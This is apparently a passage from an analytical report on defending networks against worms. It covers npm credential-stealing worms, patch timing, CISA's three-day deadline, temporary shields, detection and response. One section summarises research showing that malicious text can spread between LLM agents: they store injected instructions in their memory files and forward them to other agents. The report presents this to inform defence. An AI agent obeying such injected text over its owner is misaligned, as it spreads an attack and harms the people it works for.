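Both measures require a list of the connections people need, and leaving one out can stop a hospital from sending scans to its doctors. Old equipment often cannot support modern identity checks, but segmentation can still protect it. For example, an administrator can put a scanner that runs Windows XP behind a firewall that only lets it exchange images with one server.

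### Worms that use stolen publishing credentials

Some worms spread through permissions that are working as intended. For example, developers download packages of JavaScript code from a registry called npm, and one program may use hundreds of them. Each package's maintainers hold credentials for publishing new versions. A worm that steals these credentials can publish infected versions and spread to the computers of developers who install them.

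Several worms did this in 2026. The Hacker News' *IronWorm and New Miasma Worm Variant Hit npm in Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reported in June that attackers had used more than 50 packages to distribute both worms. In July somebody used a stolen publishing credential to release infected versions of a package from Jscrambler, a company that sells protection for JavaScript code. The Hacker News linked that malware to IronWorm.

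ChainDrop followed in August and infected over 400 packages, according to Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported more than 1,300 compromised versions and 2 billion combined downloads a month. Download counts indicate how widely developers use the packages, not how many machines the worm infected.

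Searching the packages for flaws would not have stopped Miasma's first wave, which infected 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traced the attack to a developer's account that an intruder had compromised through a malicious add-on for a code editor. The intruder then added malicious code to the packages and did not need a flaw in them to do so. A search for flaws can prevent some attacks of this kind, because others begin with an insecure automated build process, according to GitHub.

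GitHub's main advice is to stop storing long-lived credentials in these build systems. Instead, the registry can give the build system a credential that works for one release and soon expires, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

Miasma showed that this is not enough by itself. Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers released the infected versions through the project's own build process, which already used short-lived credentials. The packages carried genuine signatures, but these only prove which process built a package, not that the maintainers wanted to release it. ChainDrop could likewise steal temporary credentials from a running build.

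Human approval closes more of this gap. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an option under which the build system can only submit a release, and a maintainer must approve it before anyone can install it. The option became available on 22 May, a week before the intruder changed Red Hat's packages. It would probably have stopped the altered packages from being released, unless a maintainer had approved them without looking closely. But it is optional, and approving every release adds work for maintainers who are already short of time.

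Other changes protect the developers who install packages. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that packages could no longer run their own scripts during installation unless the developer allowed it. Malicious code can still run later, when the developer uses the package, but the worm loses its fastest way to spread. Several popular packages need installation scripts to work, so developers have to approve those packages individually.

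GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now also waits until a release is three days old before suggesting it. Red Hat dates the malicious change to 29 May and disclosed it on 1 June, so a three-day wait might have been just long enough. Security updates are exempt, because delaying them would leave known flaws open.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose each infected maintainer would infect 20 others. If 90% of developers blocked installation scripts, and this protected them completely, the number would fall to two. If 60% of the remaining developers waited long enough for somebody to remove the infected release, the number would fall further, to 0.8, and the worm would die out.

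### Worms that pass between AI agents

An AI agent can also spread malicious instructions through the text it reads and writes. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on three open-source programs for running personal agents, using their own accounts and isolated machines. An agent read a malicious message, saved part of it in its working files, later reread that part and passed it to another agent. The text spread through chains of three agents without further human action, including a chain that linked different programs.

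The attack used no software flaw. Each agent did only what its permissions allowed, but it followed instructions from a stranger's text instead of from its owner. Zha and Wang searched the programs' source code and found 31 kinds of stored file or other saved state that could carry such text back to the language model. The search helped locate the danger, but programmers could not remove it by simply correcting a mistake in each place, because an agent needs to read its own notes.

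They also varied the permissions in one of the three programs.

| What the agent was allowed to do | Malicious text stayed in its files | Malicious text spread |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also stopped the agent from doing its ordinary work. Zha and Wang therefore propose limits that depend on what the agent has already read. Their system labels text from outside, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. It keeps labelled files away from the language model while the agent can take risky actions, such as running commands or sending messages. If the agent has to read outside text, it loses those abilities until a separate check clears it. The agent also cannot change its basic instructions or save free-form text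 as trusted memory.

These rules stopped every attack the paper had demonstrated in the program used for testing. The paper also proves that no such worm can persist under them, provided the system checks every relevant read and never loses a label. That is hard to guarantee in software that connects to many other services.

The rules may also be too strict for some jobs. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages and then send replies, a sequence the rules treat as dangerous. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued in their tests, but an owner would probably still need to approve many replies or restrict the assistant to a few known recipients.

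## Compared with patching, detection and response

Most organisations already install patches, watch for intruders and clean up after the ones that get in. These practices affect the same quantities in the spread model as closing openings in advance does: the share of machines a worm can exploit (v), the number of attacks each infected machine makes per day (a), the chance that an attack succeeds (q) and the rate at which owners clean infected machines (g).

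### How a patch reaches a machine

After a software maker releases a patch, the owner has to learn that it exists, find out which machines need it, try it on a few of them, agree on a time to restart the rest, install it and check that the installation worked. Phones and laptops do most of this automatically, but a hospital cannot let a server that holds patient records restart whenever an update arrives.

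Some patches also have to pass through a second organisation. If a firewall contains a flawed piece of open-source code, its owner cannot install a patch until the open-source project has fixed the code and the firewall's maker has built and released its own update.

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly study of breaches. SecurityWeek reports that in the 2026 edition the median time for full patching was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed patching, since organisations never fully patched most of the flaws.

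The share of these flaws that organisations patched fell from 38% to 26%, but they seem to have patched about as many as before, because the median organisation had 50% more to patch than the year before. An organisation that patched 38% of 100 flaws would have fixed 38, and if it then patched 26% of 150, it would have fixed 39. This is only a rough check, because it mixes a median with an overall share. Verizon summarised the problem as "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

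The workload has probably grown since the study, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Project Glasswing began sending thousands of reports to maintainers after that period.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck sells this kind of data. The table shows how long after publication the evidence appeared.

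| First evidence of attacks | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years later | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years later | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years later | 55 | 11% |

For 61% of these flaws, an owner who installed the patch within a month would have been protected before the first known attack. Installing it on the first day would have beaten the first attack for at most another 15%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from installing patches at all. But these figures understate the value of speed, because they cover only the first attack and most victims are attacked later. An owner who patches three days after the first attack may still do so before other attackers copy it.

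The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, so attackers seem to be getting faster. But the share of flaws they used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

*M-Trends 2026*, a report from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

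The two companies' figures are compatible. Mandiant counts from the patch's release and VulnCheck from publication. Mandiant also reports a mean, which a few early attacks can lower sharply. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days, although fast patching could have helped with nine of the ten. Mandiant's figure is good evidence that some serious attacks use zero-days, but it does not show that patching is usually too late.

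### The race after a patch comes out

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. Three days after release, 93% of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with 50% if owners patched half of the remaining machines every three days.

| Days after release | Still open, if half are patched every 30 days | Still open, if half are patched every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
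| 3 | 93% | 50% |
| 7 | 85% | 20% |
| 14 | 72% | 4% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 59 | 26% | almost none |

The last row matches the gap between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. At the slower pace, machines wait an average of 43 days, which matches Verizon's figure if that figure is a mean. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean, but SecurityWeek calls it a median.

The difference in pace greatly affects how far a worm spreads. The worm in the earlier worked example attacks one machine a day and succeeds 38.7% of the time, while owners need ten days on average to clean a machine. Suppose it relies on a single flaw that every machine has, and starts from one machine on the day the patch comes out. Infections grow until the share of open machines falls to 26%. At the slower pace this takes 59 days, and by then one infection has become about 700. At the faster pace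 it takes six days, and one infection has become about two.

The calculation assumes that owners eventually patch every machine. If they never patch 10% of them, this worm still dies out, but one that attacked ten machines a day would keep spreading, because its threshold is only 2.6%.

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old code with the new. Condon, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*, expects them to do this "in short order" for devices at the edge of a network.

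Faster discovery can therefore leave systems more exposed if installation does not speed up too. Suppose software makers publish two patches a month that apply to a particular server, and the owner takes 43 days on average to install each one. The server has about three published but unpatched flaws at any time. If AI-assisted search raises the number of patches to ten a month, the server has about 14. To get back to three, the owner would have to install each patch in about nine days.

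The additional flaws were already on the server. As in Rescorla's argument, whether publishing them does more harm than good therefore depends on how many of them attackers would have found anyway.

The feared surge in attacks has not yet appeared in VulnCheck's data. The number of published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number newly known to have been used in attacks grew by only 10%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier periods. VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws.

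This is reassuring but preliminary, since evidence of attacks often appears months after publication. It also describes attackers who can work on only so many flaws at once. A worm that writes its own exploits would be less limited by the attackers' time.

### CISA's three-day deadline

Nobody can patch everything at once, so owners have to choose what to patch first. To help, CISA started a list of exploited flaws in 2021 and gave federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one. The deadline was usually 14 to 21 days, according to 陳's *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (2026).

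In June 2026 CISA replaced this system with a directive known as BOD 26-04, which applies to civilian federal agencies. It sets the deadline for each flaw by asking four questions:

- Can anyone on the internet reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

The agency has three days, including weekends, to fix a listed flaw on a machine exposed to the internet if an attacker can automate the attack and gain total control. 陳 reads CISA's table as setting the same deadline if the attacker can do only one of these. Other flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent can wait until the machine's next major upgrade.

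Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the deadline can change with the circumstances, so an agency that takes a vulnerable server off the internet, for example, may get more time to patch it. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, requires cloud companies to adopt matching rules by the same date.

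In the three-day cases, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already broken in. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, CISA requires this because a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside. The deadline was first used for a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway that companies place at the edge of their networks. A threat summary on Mondaq reports that intruders had already installed back doors on many of these gateways when agencies received the order.

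CISA's guidance suggests how to fit both jobs into three days. An agency should decide within two hours whether it needs to investigate. Within a day, it should save any evidence that would be lost when the machine is switched off, install the patch and begin containing any intrusion. It should have a written report by the end of the third day. Saving evidence before patching leaves the machine vulnerable a little longer. That delay matters little against a worm as slow as the Toronto one, but it would matter against a worm as fast as Slammer.

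Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that it does not cover flaws that have no patch, or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. CISA has nevertheless continued to set short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until 29 October to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

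CISA's list also misses many flaws that attackers are using. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to see what attackers do to them. In the first half of 2026, it recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were on the list. An agency that patched listed flaws first would have left the other 49 for later.

The directive also concentrates on machines that face the internet. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports CISA's explanation that intruders inside a network mostly rely on valid passwords and poor configuration, for which segmentation and stronger logins are better remedies than patching. That is a fair description of human intruders, but the Toronto worm also exploited known flaws inside the network. Such a worm could exploit a flaw that an agency has left unpatched until the next upgrade.

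AI-driven worms could also change the answer to the third question. Some attacks are hard to automate because a skilled person has to adapt them to each target, but the worm's language model does this adapting itself. If attackers could automate many more attacks, many more flaws would qualify for urgent treatment, and the directive would be somewhat less useful for prioritising them.

### Shields that work before the patch

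An owner who cannot patch in time can sometimes block the attack instead. The simplest way is to switch off the vulnerable service, but that also cuts off the people who need it. A temporary shield is a more selective option, which leaves the flaw in place but blocks the behaviour an exploit depends on.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that uses AI agents to write such shields for Linux machines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026) describes how it works:

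1. An agent finds a flaw in a program or reads about one that somebody else has disclosed.
2. It reproduces the exploit to confirm that the flaw is real.
3. It writes a small program that runs inside the core of the operating system and blocks the vulnerable operation without a restart.
4. The security team can first run the shield in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and then approve it.
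5. Each machine checks the shield's digital signature before loading it, and drops the shield once the real patch arrives.

In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex blocked an attack through the Java4Shell flaw. One experiment by the tool's makers is thin evidence. It does not show how often shields block legitimate requests, or how well they work when an attacker looks for another way to trigger the same flaw.

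The second weakness is serious against a worm that retries. Suppose a shield stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. At the Toronto worm's 44% success rate, each attempt would have a 4.4% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would be 36%. Such a shield lowers q and gives defenders more time to patch, while one that blocked every way of triggering the flaw would lower v, as a patch does.

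Shields could be very helpful in the days between a flaw's disclosure and the patch's installation, when a worm can read about the flaw and most machines still have it. They cannot help with a flaw that no defender has found. The owner also has to protect the system that distributes shields, since anyone who could sign one could run code deep inside every machine that accepts it.

### Detection and response

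Endpoint detection software runs on each machine and watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a web server suddenly creating administrator accounts. It can block an attack as it happens, which lowers q, or find an infected machine and cut it off from the network, which has the same effect as raising g.

Raising g can stop a worm even if owners close no openings. But to stop one that spreads as fast as the Toronto worm, they would have to isolate infected machines within about 1.4 days on average.

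Organisations are usually much slower than that. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, up from 11 the year before. Organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in only 52% of cases. They learned of it from outsiders in 34% and from the attackers in the other 14%.

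These figures may be too pessimistic for a worm. Some of Mandiant's cases involved spies who worked hard to stay hidden, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. An AI-driven worm would probably be easier to notice, because it makes many failed attempts, copies very large files and uses graphics chips heavily. But it writes different code for each machine, so software that looks for known malicious files would often miss it. Kutscher recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead.

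The larger difficulty is coverage. Mandiant warns that endpoint detection often cannot run on devices at the edge of a network, or on hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual machines on one server. One back door found on such equipment went unnoticed for 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

Suppose owners isolate an infected machine after one day if it has detection software and after 14 days if it does not. If every machine is exploitable, R is 5.4 when no machines have the software and 2.4 when 60% do. It falls below 1 only when coverage reaches about 88%. If owners have already closed every opening on half the machines, coverage of about 68% is enough. Repair and detection therefore each reduce how much of the other is needed, and machines without detection software most need repair.

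After an alert, incident responders isolate the affected machines, find out how the intruder got in, remove the intruder and restore the systems. This raises g in the model. If responders restore a machine without closing the opening, the worm can infect it again, as happened with Code Red. Mandiant recommends a separate recovery environment, where staff can clean and check systems before reconnecting them.

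Responders have little time because criminals often pass access to one another. In 2022 the median time between a first break-in and the arrival of a second criminal group was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, often because the first group installed the second's software during the break-in. Mandiant therefore advises treating even minor alerts as urgent. Criminals also destroy backups and the servers that check passwords. A worm that did the same would lower g when owners needed to raise it.

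### Penetration tests, bounties and takedowns

Many organisations hire testers to break in once a year. The test lowers v if the owner fixes what the testers find, but a single tester misses many openings. In the university trial, none of the ten professionals found more than 27% of the openings that the ten found in total.

In the earlier example with five kinds of opening, each on 20% of machines, removing 27% of each kind would lower v from 67% to 55% and R from 2.6 to 2.1. New openings would appear before the next test. Mandiant suggests also using such exercises to measure how long the security team takes to notice the attack. That gives the owner an estimate of g under realistic conditions, although a team that knows a test is coming may do better than usual.

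A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Like any other search for flaws, it lowers v only after the maker has written a patch and owners have installed it. Bounties attract many searchers at little fixed cost, but they also encourage people to send as many reports as possible, and AI has made reports easy to write. The Center for Internet Security notes that a backlog of reports led curl to close its bug bounty and the company HackerOne to close its Internet Bug Bounty programme.

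Taking down the servers that control infected machines can stop those machines from attacking, which lowers *a*. But the machines remain vulnerable, as Kimwolf's quick recovery showed, and an AI-driven worm may have no control servers. The nearest equivalent for the Toronto worm would be to cut off the infected machines that run its language model.

### The practices side by side

The table rates each practice against four kinds of worm. The Toronto worm faced none of these defences, so the ratings are judgements based on the model and on evidence about ordinary attacks. The third kind includes any worm that can find or buy flaws unknown to the software's makers. The fourth kind logs in with passwords or keys it has stolen from other machines.

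| Practice | What it changes | Fixed exploits | Adaptive, known flaws | Adaptive, zero-days | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | v | Strong | Strong if fast and nearly complete | None until a patch exists | None |
| Temporary shields | v or q | Strong | Partial: the worm may find a way round | None until someone finds the flaw | None |
| Searching software for flaws | v, after patching | Strong if it finds the flaw first | Weak: the flaws are already public | Partial | None |
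| Bug bounties | v, after patching | Partial | Weak | Partial | None |
| Red-teaming networks often | v | Partial | Strong for the most obvious openings | Weak | Partial: finds stored and reused passwords |
| Annual penetration test | v, for a while | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Reducing the attack surface | v and the machines a worm can reach | Strong if it removes the service | Partial: some services must stay | Partial, even for flaws nobody knows | Partial: limits where a password works |
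| Endpoint detection | q and g | Strong if it recognises the worm | Partial | Partial | Weak: logins look normal |
| Incident response | g | Weak if the worm is fast | Partial | Partial | Partial, if staff also change passwords |
| Takedown | a | Partial if the worm has control servers | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Patching has the best ratings in the first two columns and the worst in the last two. Surface reduction, detection and response are seldom decisive, but each helps somewhat against every kind of worm. An owner who does not know which kind will arrive therefore has good reason not to spend everything on finding and patching flaws.

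Searching software for flaws is most valuable against zero-days, because it lets defenders fix them before an attacker finds them. Patching and shielding cannot begin until defenders know what to fix. Searching adds little against known flaws, because the owner only has to install the patch.

### Whether the basics are enough

Several security executives think that AI-driven worms require no new defences. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Mike Wilkes, the security chief of Aikido Security, concludes that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation". He recommends keeping an inventory of every device, removing default passwords, dividing the network, limiting everyone's access rights and watching for unusual use of graphics chips. He would also block attacks on a new flaw within hours and patch it within days. He advises companies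 not to buy products advertised as protection against AI malware. His employer sells security products, so this last piece of advice is not an obvious attempt to sell new ones.

The table mostly supports him. His list includes surface reduction, detection and fast patching, so it has some effect in every column. Following it would have closed all the openings the Toronto team planted, since none was a zero-day.

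Organisations may not be able to do these things thoroughly enough. Verizon's patching figures suggest that many cannot, and even the university's strict patching did not keep out any of the ten professionals. Wilkes himself says that large companies are full of exceptions and old equipment. Trevor Horwitz, TrustNet's security chief, argues in the same article that this mess makes a real network harder for a worm than a laboratory one. The mess might slow a worm down, but each exception could also let it in.

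The headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, expresses the opposite view, and it is right if taken literally. Exploits were the most common way in among the cases reported by Verizon and Mandiant, but they accounted for only 31% and 32% of them, so even perfect patching would have left about two thirds of the break-ins. SecurityWeek lists phone calls that trick staff, access left by earlier intruders and stolen credentials among the other routes in Mandiant's cases. In the example with five kinds of opening, patching that removed two kinds everywhere would lower R only from 2.6 to 1.9.

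In SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which issues digital certificates, objects to reading Verizon's data "purely as a patching crisis" and stresses the connection between unpatched flaws and the security of people's and programs' identities. Sectigo sells identity products, but the last column of the table supports his view that patching does nothing about a stolen password.

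The headline is a good argument against relying on patches alone, but installing them quickly still matters. Both studies found that attackers used exploits more often than any other route, and in the race above, faster installation reduced a worm's peak from about 700 infections to two.

The Toronto team proposes reducing the attack surface as well as patching faster. Reducing the attack surface covers more of the table than patching does, but it needs to be nearly complete. If owners remove four of the five kinds of opening from 80% of the machines that have them, and leave the fifth alone, the exploitable share falls from 67% to 32% and R falls from 2.6 to 1.2, so the worm still spreads. If the same owners also cut the average time to clean a machine from ten days to seven, R falls to 0.9 and the worm dies out.
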